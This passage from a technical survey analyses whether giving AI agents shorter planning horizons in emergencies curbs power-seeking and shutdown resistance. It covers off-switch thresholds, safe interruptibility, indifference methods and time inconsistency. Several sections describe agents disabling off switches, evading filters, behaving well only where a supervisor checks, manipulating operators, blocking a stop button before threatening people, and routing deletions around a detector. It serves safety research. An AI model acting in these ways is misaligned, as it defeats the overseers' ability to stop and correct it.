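In this example, the agent can go up to a state where it stays forever, or go to an intermediate state from which it chooses one of two final states. Rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that the agent prefers the branch with the extra choice is (3 + γ)/6, which is 50% at γ = 0, 58% at γ = 0.5 and 66% at γ = 0.99. Cutting the effective horizon from 100 steps (γ = 0.99) to 2 (γ = 0.5) removes only about half of the excess over 50%.

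This is because the extra choice comes early. The intermediate state carries 1 − γ of the total weight and has an average reward of 1/2, while the better of the two final states carries the remaining γ and has an average reward of 2/3. If the choice came k steps after the first move instead of one, its share of the weight would be γᵏ and the probability would be 1/2 + γᵏ/6. For a choice ten steps away, this is 65% at γ = 0.99 and 50.02% at γ = 0.5. A short horizon therefore nearly removes the incentive to seek distant options, but leaves much of the incentive to seek near ones.

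Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, found the same pattern when he computed power in grid mazes for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99. A short-sighted agent's power is spread over all the maze's junctions, since each offers several immediate moves, while a far-sighted agent's power is concentrated in a few cells near the centre. In one maze, two junctions offered the same number of immediate moves, but the first was at least 10 steps from the far corner and the second was within 7 steps of every cell. Only the far-sighted agent had much more power at the second junction.

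This could matter for conflict, because agents that all value the same few places are likely to compete for them. In a later experiment, Harris found that preventing two agents from occupying the same cell made short-sighted agents agree more about which positions were useful, and far-sighted agents agree less. These are small grids with perfect planners, so the result is suggestive at most.

The best-known conclusion of Turner and colleagues is that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down. This rests on a separate theorem for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states, and a shutdown state counts as a set of only one. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with γ near 1 would gather resources at the expense of other agents.

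These results describe optimal policies under rewards assigned to states without regard to what the states mean. Designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling, so even if most shuffled versions favour power-seeking, that doesn't give the probability that a real agent will seek power. Turner's thesis extends the results to many decision-makers that are not optimal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that an agent's options can only partly be ranked by how much power they give, so this ranking doesn't predict the agent's behaviour in many situations. It predicts behaviour better when the agent has a chance of near-absolute power.

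The theory also shows why power-seeking is hard to separate from care to avoid damage. Turner and colleagues consider a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their results suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it leaves fewer options. The same incentive makes an agent avoid shutdown, and it is absent at γ = 0 in the example with random rewards.

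### The patience needed to remove an off switch

How short must a horizon be before power stops being worth its price? Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works this out for one kind of power, freedom from shutdown. An agent earns a constant reward per step, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. It can instead take control, which uses up one step's reward, may carry a further cost C, and ends the risk for good. With C = 0, taking control pays if

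γ > (1 − √p)/(1 − p).

The threshold is about 0.91 when p is 1%, 0.76 when p is 10% and 0.59 when p is 50%. The more likely people are to shut the agent down, the shorter the horizon at which resistance becomes worthwhile. If an alarm makes operators more likely to press the button, the horizon must therefore shrink further to have the same effect. At γ = 0.5, taking control is not worthwhile in this model for any value of p.

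An agent with a longer horizon will also give up more reward to take control. At γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk, it would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward, compared with fewer than four at γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves more generally that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate its shutdown button.

Saklakov's agent faces almost the same decision as the robot with the loose wheel, since both can spend one step to remove a threat to all their later rewards. With a 10% hazard, the robot repairs its wheel if γ is above about 0.80, and Saklakov's agent removes its off switch if γ is above about 0.76. The thresholds differ slightly because the robot might still break down during the repair, whereas the takeover in Saklakov's model always succeeds. A horizon short enough to stop the agent from removing its off switch would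 therefore also stop the robot from repairing its wheel.

Because the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, these thresholds are too low for any agent that might fail. Saklakov also says that the theorems of Turner and colleagues cover almost all reward functions, but they cover only a majority of the shuffled versions of a reward function. The thresholds do not depend on the stronger claim because they follow from his own model.

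### Holtman's short-time-horizon agent

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a short horizon as a deliberate safety feature for future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. His agent learns a model of the world from experience, then uses receding-horizon control, planning in an altered copy of that model in which only the next N steps exist. Holtman also uses planning in an altered world to design a stop button that the agent has no direct incentive to protect.

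He claims three benefits for the short horizon. The first is that the agent will never start a plan whose investments bring returns only after more than N steps, which makes it easier for overseers to foresee where its actions are leading. This follows from the construction, provided that no terminal value includes those later returns. But the claim doesn't cover investments that bring returns sooner, and an agent that makes one of these after another can accumulate a great deal without ever having planned to.

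The second benefit, Holtman argues, is that if the reward function wrongly scores an event in the far future, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety. But the agent would also ignore correct scores for far-off events, such as a large negative reward for a flood that today's action would cause next month.

Finally, if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short horizon by preparing something that takes longer than N steps, which the agent would not foresee. Anyone else could exploit the same weakness, including a thief who wants to lure a delivery robot into a van.

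Holtman's agent always plans over a short horizon, whereas an agent that shortens its horizon only during an alarm plans far ahead the rest of the time and can gather power then. Switching to a short horizon removes the reason to gain more power during the emergency, but the agent keeps the power it already has.

### Two choices and two thresholds

It can be hard to find one horizon that deals with both power-seeking and irreversible harm. Suppose, for example, that the delivery robot has two independent choices.

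It can reserve a charging bay for its own use. This costs 1 now and yields 0.2 per step from step 5 onward. The robot takes the bay if

0.2γ⁵/(1 − γ) > 1,

which holds for γ above about 0.889.

It can also drive across a resident's flower bed. This gains 1 now, and from the next step on it costs 0.1 per step, forever, in damage that the reward function counts. The robot refuses if

0.1γ/(1 − γ) > 1,

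which holds for γ above about 0.909.

At every value of γ, the robot takes the bay, ruins the flower bed, or does both. It ruins the flower bed when γ is below 0.909 and takes the bay when γ is above 0.889, so it does both between those thresholds. A fixed lookahead without discounting doesn't help, because the robot takes the bay if it looks at least 10 steps ahead and ruins the flower bed unless it looks at least 11 steps ahead.

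The result depends on the numbers. If the damage were 0.2 per step instead of 0.1, the robot would refuse to cross the flower bed at any γ above 0.833, and every γ between 0.833 and 0.889 would prevent both actions. Such a range exists for any damage above about 0.125 per step. A designer who knew all the robot's choices in advance could look for a γ in this range, but the same γ has to work for every choice. No γ does if the threshold for avoiding even one slow, small harm is higher than the threshold for seeking even one source of power.

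The next case is power that pays at once. Suppose the robot can spend 1 to take over a traffic signal, which then yields 2 per step from the next step onward because the robot always has right of way. The net values of the three actions are:

| γ | Reserve charging bay | Cross flower bed | Take over signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.99 | +0.90 | +1.0 |
| 0.85 | −0.41 | +0.43 | +10.3 |
| 0.9 | +0.18 | +0.10 | +17.0 |
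| 0.99 | +18.0 | −8.9 | +197.0 |

The robot takes over the signal at any γ above 1/3, so it does this even with an effective horizon of two steps. An agent would have to be almost completely myopic to avoid taking this kind of power.

*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* illustrates the general point with an AI system that must fetch coffee within five minutes. If the system cannot take over the world in that time, trying to would not help it get the coffee. How long a horizon has to be before power becomes worth seeking depends on how fast the agent can gain and use that power. According to the essay, many ways of taking over probably require a fair amount of patience, which is the best reason to think that short horizons help.

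There is some reason to expect that emergencies raise the share of power that brings benefits quickly, and a short horizon does not reduce an agent's incentive to seek that kind of power. Savings, reputation and research bring benefits slowly, so an agent in an emergency has little use for them. Control over the immediate surroundings, such as right of way, a locked door, a blocked account or the authority to ignore an operator, can help within seconds or minutes. A software agent that detects an intruder, for example, might benefit at once from taking over every administrator account. This expectation is an inference from what is useful in an emergency, and the theorems about power neither prove nor disprove it.

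In an emergency, an agent can also take many irreversible actions that have quick benefits, such as deleting data to stop a leak or breaking through a barrier. If these actions do their damage slowly, an agent with a short planning horizon will take them too readily.

### The debate over myopia as a safety property

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an agent with no interest in later rewards will act as if they did not exist. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an alignment forum, disputes this with a thought experiment. An agent that presses a button gains 1 in the current episode but loses 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. Refraining means giving up reward now for more later. In the post, this choice represents deception, such as when an AI system behaves well in training to keep the chance of pursuing its own goals after release.

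An agent that cares only about the current episode might still refrain from pressing if it thinks its predecessors reason exactly as it does, because it may then treat its own choice as good evidence of what its predecessor did. If they all press, the agent gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If none of them press, its total is 0.

Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it has reached. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has already passed, it expects to lose more than the 1 it would gain. An agent that cannot tell training from real use is in a similar position. An agent might also suspect that an earlier version of itself is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, and so serve the earlier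 version's interests.

The post suggests building agents with a deliberately simple decision theory, so that they never cooperate with copies of themselves for these reasons and are always sure of who and where they are. One commenter replies that giving an AI such specific beliefs is probably about as hard as aligning it. Another expects that current training methods already teach reward-seeking agents to refuse such bargains, if the training includes similar situations, but still worries about agents that are unsure whether they are in a simulation.

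These objections apply to systems that can reason about their own situation, and for those systems setting γ to zero may not be enough. They don't affect a delivery robot whose planner adds up the next ten rewards, because that planner doesn't represent copies or simulations.

Two further objections in the post apply more widely. Myopia limits when rewards count but not what they are for. An agent could have the short-sighted goal of not pressing the button, and any sequence of actions is optimal for some short-sighted goal. Knowing that an agent is myopic therefore never proves that it is safe. The post replies that training is unlikely to produce the most worrying of these goals, because they are more complicated than the goal the designers intended.

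It also distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking. An agent rewarded one step at a time may still learn to plan over many steps. Designers can avoid this problem by writing the horizon into a planner's code, as Holtman does, but not by training a neural network to be short-sighted. For evidence on how well such training works, we can look to experiments with language models.

A myopic agent can also gain by interfering with whatever produces its reward, if the interference works fast enough. *MONA* (2025) presents a training method that relies on an overseer's approval for foresight, and proves that the trained agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control the approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that a bad action will turn out well. A short horizon does not remove this incentive, because deceiving the overseer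 increases the agent's reward within the same step. One proposed remedy is to have the overseer judge the action from a position that the action cannot affect, but the overseer still needs information about the action, and that information can be manipulative.

### The value of keeping an option open

If a short horizon keeps the agent from accounting for irreversible harm, the designer can try to add a penalty for that harm that applies as soon as the agent acts. Economists worked out the basis for such a penalty in the 1970s, when they studied decisions such as whether to dam a valley. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and, independently, Claude Henry (1974) showed that when an action is irreversible and the decision-maker will learn more later, comparing average costs and benefits favours the action too much. This comparison omits option value, which is the value of being able to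 use the new information if one waits.

Suppose the unclassified object in the side street turns out to be a cardboard box. The robot can crush it to get past, which gains 1. There is an even chance that the box is empty and an even chance that it holds goods worth 1.6, which are then lost on the next step. By the next step, the camera will also have settled which it is. The two sensible choices are worth

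crushing now: 1 − 0.8γ

waiting to see: 0.5γ

The second figure is the 50% chance that the box is empty and the robot can crush it one step later. Crushing the box immediately has a positive value at every γ, so a robot that compares it only with never crushing the box will crush it. But waiting is better if γ is above about 0.77. At γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 0.50 and crushing immediately 0.21. At γ = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.25 and crushing immediately 0.60, so the short-sighted robot destroys a box that might have been full.

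The designer can correct this without lengthening the robot's horizon. A penalty of 0.4 for crushing anything unidentified lowers the value of crushing now to 0.20 at γ = 0.5, and the robot waits. Someone still has to look far enough ahead to set the penalty, but they can do it in advance, with plenty of time.

The economic argument assumes that waiting is the reversible choice, but a robot on a side street with a car approaching may lose its chance to leave if it waits for more information. Option value then favours moving, and a rule that always favours inaction would make the wrong choice here.

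### Penalties for side effects

A designer cannot list every flower bed and cardboard box. Turner's thesis therefore develops a general charge, attainable utility preservation. Besides its task, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which it never pursues. At each step, it estimates how much its action would change its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. Leaving aside a scaling factor, its reward becomes

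R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is the value the agent could attain on auxiliary goal i after an action, ∅ means doing nothing, n is the number of auxiliary goals and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a factory robot spills paint, it becomes less able to achieve any goal that involves a clean floor, so the penalty rises even though nobody thought to mention paint.

Turner found that the method produced careful behaviour in small grid worlds even when the auxiliary goals were random. It also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die by simple rules, and it did not make the agent worse at its task there. The tests in both settings involved no emergencies.

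The penalty applies immediately, so it affects even an agent whose task horizon is a single step. Because the formula takes the absolute value of each change, it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. In principle, the method can therefore make the robot refuse both actions in the example of the charging bay and the flower bed, which no single γ could do. Suppose the auxiliary goals gain and lose by the same amounts as the task, with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 for the auxiliary goals. The penalty is then about 19 for the bay, 9.9 for the flower bed and 198 for the traffic signal. Each penalty outweighs what the robot could gain, so the robot refuses all three actions at any task discount factor up to 0.99.

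This depends on the auxiliary goals having a long horizon, even though the task has a short one. At λ = 1, a discount factor of 0.5 for those goals would make the penalty for crossing the flower bed only 0.1, and a myopic robot would still cross to gain 1. To prevent this, the discount factor for the auxiliary goals has to exceed 0.909, the same threshold above which the robot would have refused based on the task reward alone. A larger λ lowers the requirement, to 0.833 at λ = 2, but it also increases the penalty for ordinary actions that have no lasting effects.

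Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under a baseline such as doing nothing. It too can have a discount factor, so that a state k steps away counts for γᵏ. If the action closes off a state 20 steps away, the penalty for that state is 0.82 at γ = 0.99, 0.12 at γ = 0.9 and about one millionth at γ = 0.5. A version without discounting penalizes any permanent loss in full, however far away the state is, but does not penalize delays. Unlike attainable utility preservation, relative reachability does not penalize gains, so it would discourage the robot from ruining the flower bed but not from taking over the traffic signal.

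Either penalty lets a designer combine a short task plan with long-range protection, but the penalty still requires sound long-range predictions. A robot can learn the long-range values in calm conditions and look them up during an alarm. This saves time but does not make the values reliable for an unfamiliar object.

Comparing each action with doing nothing also causes problems in an emergency. If a car is about to hit the robot, doing nothing means losing almost every ability the robot has. Attainable utility preservation penalizes driving back to the kerb because preserving those abilities differs greatly from the result of doing nothing. With a large λ, the penalty could keep the robot in the car's path. Relative reachability would neither penalize nor reward the escape. A designer could instead compare each action with a planned retreat to the kerb, as long as the robot can still predict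 whether the retreat would succeed.

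## Mathematical results: whether the agent will avoid, disable or exploit the switch

If an agent's far-sighted planner can predict the alarm that will shorten its horizon, it can also account for the alarm's effects. The switch then works like an interruption in which another controller takes over for a while and usually collects less reward. Whether the agent tries to prevent the switch depends mainly on whether the model it plans or learns with includes it.

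### What an alarm costs the planner

Suppose an alarm will go off at the next step and put the delivery robot into its emergency mode for ten steps. The robot earns 1 per step in normal mode and 0.2 in emergency mode, so the alarm costs 0.8 per step. The present value of that cost is

0.8(γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰),

which is about 7.6 at γ = 0.99, 4.7 at γ = 0.9 and 0.8 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.99, a planner whose model includes the switch would give up as much as 7.6 to prevent the alarm. A planner with the same goal and horizon whose model omits the switch expects to go on earning 1 per step, so it would give up nothing. The rise with γ is an instance of the result from Thornley that more patient agents will pay more to manipulate a shutdown button.

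Some ways of preventing an alarm are desirable, such as slowing down before a blind corner or choosing a wider street. But the robot could also approach strange objects from an angle that its camera covers badly, so that the detector doesn't flag them. Both kinds of prevention save the same 7.6, and the planner will choose whichever otherwise loses less reward, unless the reward function separately penalizes the danger that the alarm is meant to detect.

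The robot can also have an incentive to trigger the emergency mode. If that mode summons a worker who carries the robot to its customer, the robot might receive 0.3 more reward per step than in normal driving. It would then give up as much as 2.8 in reward to set off a false alarm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates Thornley's model of this choice, in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The agent reliably makes a press less likely if it prefers the outcome without one, and more likely if it prefers the outcome with one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent plans by backward induction, working out its last choices first and then the earlier ones.

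An agent that values the two outcomes equally has no reason to interfere, so one early proposal was to compensate the agent for its loss. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call this utility indifference and describe the compensation as finely tuned. In the example, the robot is indifferent when the compensation is 0.8 per step. At 0.85, it gains about 0.47 from each alarm, so it has a reason to cause alarms. At 0.75, it has an equally strong reason to prevent them.

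### Safely interruptible agents

Agents that learn from experience can acquire the same incentives without an explicit model of the switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The designers want the robot to fetch boxes, but if it treats the shutdowns as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors.

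Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. A function I gives the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, for example because the robot is near a cliff edge or an operator has sent a signal. At each step, an interruption policy chooses the agent's action with probability θI, and the agent's ordinary "base" policy chooses it otherwise. The number θ, between 0 and 1, limits how reliably the agent obeys interruptions.

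The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and every interruption policy, there is some schedule of θ rising to 1 under which the base policy becomes optimal in the long run. "Optimal" here means optimal assuming no further interruption ever happens. The interruption policy can be anything, including a planner with a two-step horizon, so the definition covers a switch to short-horizon planning as well as a full stop.

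Whether a learning agent has this property can depend on a single term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each estimating the total discounted reward after action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

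Suppose an alarm makes the delivery robot brake whenever it enters the side street. Q-learning values entering the street by the best action available there, even though the robot brakes. The forced braking affects only its estimate of the value of braking. Sarsa values entering the street by the braking that actually occurs, so it assigns the street a lower value than it would without the alarm, and the robot learns to avoid the street.

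An agent can learn to avoid interruptions even in a two-state environment. At γ = 0.5, suppose it can earn 1 per step by passing through a state where interruptions happen, or 0.9 per step by staying away from that state. Without interruptions, the first option is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If θ is at least 0.5, interruptions reduce the first option's value to less than 1.75, so an agent that takes them into account stays away. Orseau and Armstrong use this example to prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. They fix this with Safe-Sarsa, whose update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own base policy instead of the action actually taken.

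The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A street with a railway crossing violates the reachability assumption, because a robot destroyed by a train cannot return to any earlier state. The need for exploration is also the reason for θ, because if the alarm made the robot brake every time, the robot would never learn what happens when it drives on.

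One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore the alarm about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes it obey more often, but it then learns more slowly about the states where alarms happen. For a dangerous street, it would be better to train the agent without interruptions in a simulator, stop the learning, and then add the switch. Orseau and Armstrong note that this works for a policy that is already optimal. Making an agent safe to interrupt is harder when it keeps learning while in use.

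They also prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic, computable environment, including those where some mistakes can't be undone. The agent's losses vanish only on average over time. No computer could run such an agent, but the result is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. The problem becomes harder still when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that interruptions may change the joint policy the agents learn.

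### How different learning rules respond to an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to any process that replaces an agent's chosen action with another, such as an emergency controller, a supervisor, a safety filter or physical damage. The paper distinguishes two ways for an agent to work around such a process. The agent can steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can adapt its policy so that the override doesn't trigger. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

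Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which next action its learning rule uses, or whether it uses one at all. Evolution strategies, for instance, use none; they try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. Earlier researchers had suggested that the difference was between off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa. But Langlois and Everitt found that "Virtual Sarsa", which is on-policy and has the same update as Safe-Sarsa, ignores overrides just as Q-learning does.

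In one experiment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one. Doing the task as intended earned a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent entered the real task, a supervisor first checked whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If so, the supervisor aborted the real task, and the agent received a penalty of 3. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch on its way to a goal. In a third, it could drink whisky that gave a small reward but made many of its later actions random.

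| Algorithm | Supervised task | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Exploits openly, supervisor aborts (−3) | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Exploits openly, supervisor aborts (−3) | No | Yes |
| Ordinary ("empirical") Sarsa | Avoids the supervisor, exploits in simulation (1) | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in simulation, exploits in reality (3) | Yes | No |

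On the supervised task, each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. The algorithm that earned the most reward was the most dangerous, because its policy behaved well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their poor rewards, because they exploit the flawed reward openly, which makes the flaw obvious.

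In the last two columns, each algorithm either left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, or disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The drawback of ignoring overrides is that the algorithm also ignores the ways it can impair itself. A delivery robot trained like this would not avoid the alarm, but it might also fail to avoid a pothole that makes its steering unreliable.

A designer who can tell the two kinds of override apart can treat them differently in the training data. Q-learning ignores the override if the data record the action the robot carried out, but treats it as part of how the world responds if they record the action the robot chose. The robot's designer could log the executed action when the emergency mode takes over and the chosen action when the steering slips. This works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it would not work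 for the supervisor above, who checked the policy's behaviour in another state.

### Holtman's interlocks

If the agent plans with an explicit model, the designer can take a more direct approach and delete the switch from the model. Holtman's stop button is based on this idea. His agent carries out the action its planner recommends in "go" mode and does nothing in "stop" mode, though Holtman says a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown policy instead. Stop mode could also run a short-horizon planner.

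The agent enters stop mode if a person presses the button, if it has run for longer than a set time, or if its planner's expected total reward exceeds a set limit. The reward limit is meant to catch a sudden growth in the agent's power before people can react. The planning model includes none of these three interlocks, so if someone in the model presses the button, the modelled agent carries on as before. The planner therefore has no direct incentive to prevent the press, and neither does the real agent, which copies the planner's actions.

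Indirect incentives to interfere with the button remain, because the planner's model still contains people who know about it. In Holtman's example, an agent rewarded for making paperclips considers threatening people to make them help. The button does nothing in the planner's model, but the model still predicts that people who can reach it would press it instead of giving in. Blocking access to the button first therefore makes the threat more effective. The incentive disappears if the overseers would always reach the button before the agent could block it, but if the agent has a good chance of getting there first, blocking the button and then making the threat may be the optimal plan.

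The delivery robot could have a much more ordinary indirect incentive. Suppose the alarm reduces the robot's reward by 0.8 per step, and 0.1 of that reduction comes from passers-by who gather round the flashing robot and block its way. If a designer deletes the mode change from the model, the passers-by are still in it, so the planner would still give up as much as 0.95 to keep the alarm from sounding.

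Holtman also concedes that an agent could damage an interlock for some unrelated reason, because its learned model is wrong, or because it takes a random exploratory action. He concludes that no single mechanism removes all the risk and that a powerful agent needs several redundant ones.

Language-model agents usually have no explicit planning model from which a designer could delete a switch. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models in three settings. The models failed to comply with authorised, verifiable requests to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases.

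### The cost of leaving the switch out

An agent that plans as if the switch did not exist will not prepare for it. Orseau and Armstrong describe this as an open problem for scheduled interruptions. If an operator shuts a robot down at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should not resist, but it should also avoid being halfway across a road when the shutdown comes.

Suppose the delivery robot faces a 20% chance of an alarm at the next step. It can first move to the kerb, where the emergency mode costs 0.2 per step instead of 0.8. Moving saves 0.6 per step for ten steps if the alarm sounds, which is worth about 1.1 in expectation. Disabling the alarm is worth about 1.5. Three planners at γ = 0.99 would value these actions as follows:

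| Planner's model | Moving to the kerb | Disabling the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the switch | 0 | 0 |
| Includes the switch | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Includes the switch, with a chance of 20% that no action can change | 1.1 | 0 |

If each action carries a penalty of 1, the planner that omits the switch neither moves to the kerb nor disables the alarm, and the one that includes the switch disables the alarm. Only the planner with the fixed chance moves to the kerb and leaves the alarm alone. Carey and Everitt call this method causal indifference. The agent plans for a weighted mix of two worlds, one in which the instruction to stop arrives and one in which it does not, and ignores any influence its actions have on which occurs.

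If the model fixes only the chance that the alarm sounds, the planner still gains 1.5 by cutting the connection between the alarm and the mode change. Carey and Everitt's version removes this incentive with a large penalty for failing to stop when the instruction arrives. The fixed chance also has to reflect how dangerous each place is. If it is 20% everywhere, the robot will prepare for an alarm as much on an empty pavement as beside a railway.

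Causal indifference removes the motive to influence the instruction, but an agent may influence it for other reasons. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent can manipulate its operator, who may then fail to request a shutdown they would have wanted. The manipulation benefits the agent even if its effect on the request is ignored, so a causally indifferent agent will still manipulate the operator. The people involved end up worse off on average than if the agent had shut down.

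Carey and Everitt therefore propose three constraints on the agent's behaviour. The agent must obey, and it must ensure that the operator asks for a shutdown whenever one is needed. It must also be "cautious", meaning that shutting it down would never leave people worse off on average. Otherwise, an agent could obey perfectly and still avoid shutdown by becoming a system that people cannot safely just switch off, such as one that runs an electricity network. Caution applies during normal operation and resembles the rule that a plan must always keep a safe fallback within reach. Checking two of the three constraints depends on what people value, which designers usually don't know.

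### Conflict between the two modes

Even if the planner neither prevents the alarm nor causes it, it may try to control what the emergency mode does. Economists have studied the human version of this problem since Strotz (1955) asked, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, when people who choose the best plan today will still follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. He concluded that they will if they discount the future at a constant rate. Such a person weighs 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1956 as in 1957, so they have no reason to revise the plan.

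A robot that always plans at γ = 0.99 meets this condition, but a robot that switches does not. At γ = 0.99, a reward at step 30 counts for 90% as much as the same reward at step 20. Once the alarm has lowered γ to 0.5, it counts for 0.1% as much. Strotz's proofs cover people whose discounting depends only on how far away a date is. They don't cover an alarm that replaces one discount rate with another, but the conflict is of the same kind.

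He describes two strategies for people who foresee it. Under precommitment, they remove some later options or arrange a penalty for departing from the plan. Under consistent planning, they choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) develops consistent planning for learning agents. A planner whose model omits the switch can use neither strategy. It is like what *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) calls a naive agent, which assumes that its future self will value things as it does now. A sophisticated agent, by contrast, correctly predicts its own later decisions.

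Precommitment can help. The robot with the loose wheel, for example, drives on at γ = 0.5 until the wheel comes off. Suppose its far-sighted planner can predict with certainty that the wheel will come loose at the next step and that the alarm will then lower γ. The planner calculates that repairing will be worth about 80 more than driving on, so it would give up as much as 79 now for a rule that makes the emergency mode tighten the wheel before doing anything else. If it cannot make such a rule, consistent planning still helps, because the robot can check its wheels before the trip.

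The same foresight can be harmful. Suppose a software agent is copying a company's files to a new server and deleting the originals. It predicts that an anomaly detector will soon put it into an emergency mode that pauses deletions, so it hands the remaining deletions to a scheduler that the detector doesn't control. The detector then goes off because the new copies are corrupt, but the scheduler deletes the originals anyway. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) anticipated this type of problem in *Corrigibility*, where they asked that an agent's shutdown behaviour carry over to any new subsystems it creates. According to Carey and Everitt's analysis, utility indifference does not ensure this, because the agent plans as if no shutdown will come. Causal indifference does much better, since the agent has to remain able to stop.

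The robot's planner already had the information about the wheel, so the alarm was no reason to change the plan. In the software agent's case, the alarm added information, because the planner had no record that the copies were corrupt. An agent cannot easily tell these cases apart in advance, which is a reason for designers, rather than the agent, to write commitments such as "tighten the wheel first".

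A sophisticated agent will seek to constrain its future self, and *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) raises the more drastic possibility that an agent could end the conflict by modifying its own preferences to make them consistent. For the robot, this would mean deleting the switch and keeping γ at 0.99. In the wheel example, deleting the switch is worth 79, the same as the repair rule, so the planner has no reason to prefer the harmless repair rule.

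### Who ends the emergency mode

Once emergency mode is running, its short horizon determines whether the robot returns to normal mode. Suppose the robot earns 0.2 per step in emergency mode and 1 per step in normal mode, but can leave emergency mode only by standing still for a three-step sensor check, during which it earns nothing. Leaving is then worth γ³/(1 − γ) and staying 0.2/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, leaving is worth 97 and staying 20. At γ = 0.5, leaving is worth 0.25 and staying 0.40, so the robot stays in emergency mode indefinitely.

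If leaving is instant, the robot can make the opposite error and leave while the danger is still present. Suppose a robot that resets itself gains 0.8 per step for five steps and then has a collision with a reward of −20. Resetting is worth −15.1 at γ = 0.99 but +0.9 at γ = 0.5, so the robot with the lower γ resets itself. In both examples, the decision depends on how soon leaving brings reward, which has little to do with whether the danger has passed.

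Letting the far-sighted planner make the decision avoids these errors but creates another. If each step in emergency mode reduces that planner's reward by 0.8, and its reward function does not fully count the danger, it will favour an exit rule that ends the mode too early.

Strotz also asked which date's self should have authority over a person's plan. He doubted that the question had a principled answer, because a person over time is like a series of different people with different interests. In practice, he suggested trusting people's decisions about future dates as long as none of those dates is close. For the robot, this favours setting the exit rule long before any alarm, when nobody gains from a quick return to normal.

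Someone must still apply the exit rule. Holtman's stop mode never ends by itself, so a person outside the agent must restart it. This prevents both errors above, but the agent stays where it stopped until that person acts, which may be too long for a robot on a railway track. Strotz also explains that people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their later circumstances and will make sacrifices to keep their options open. An exit rule that nobody can override would be a disadvantage whenever the alarm was false.

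Strotz opens his paper with a line from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. This works because the crew cannot hear the Sirens but can tell when the ship has passed them. The robot likewise needs someone who can observe the danger but gains nothing from either mode, such as a remote operator with a working camera feed. A timer would not be enough, because it measures only how long the robot has been in emergency mode.

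## Mathematical results and simulations: risk aversion compared with short-sightedness

Risk aversion and the planning horizon are separate settings, but they interact. Even a risk-averse agent ignores losses beyond its horizon, so shortening the horizon after an alarm can make it take more risks.

### Three ways to score an uncertain outcome

Suppose the delivery robot can take the main road, which earns 4 for certain, or a shortcut, which earns 5.5 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise.

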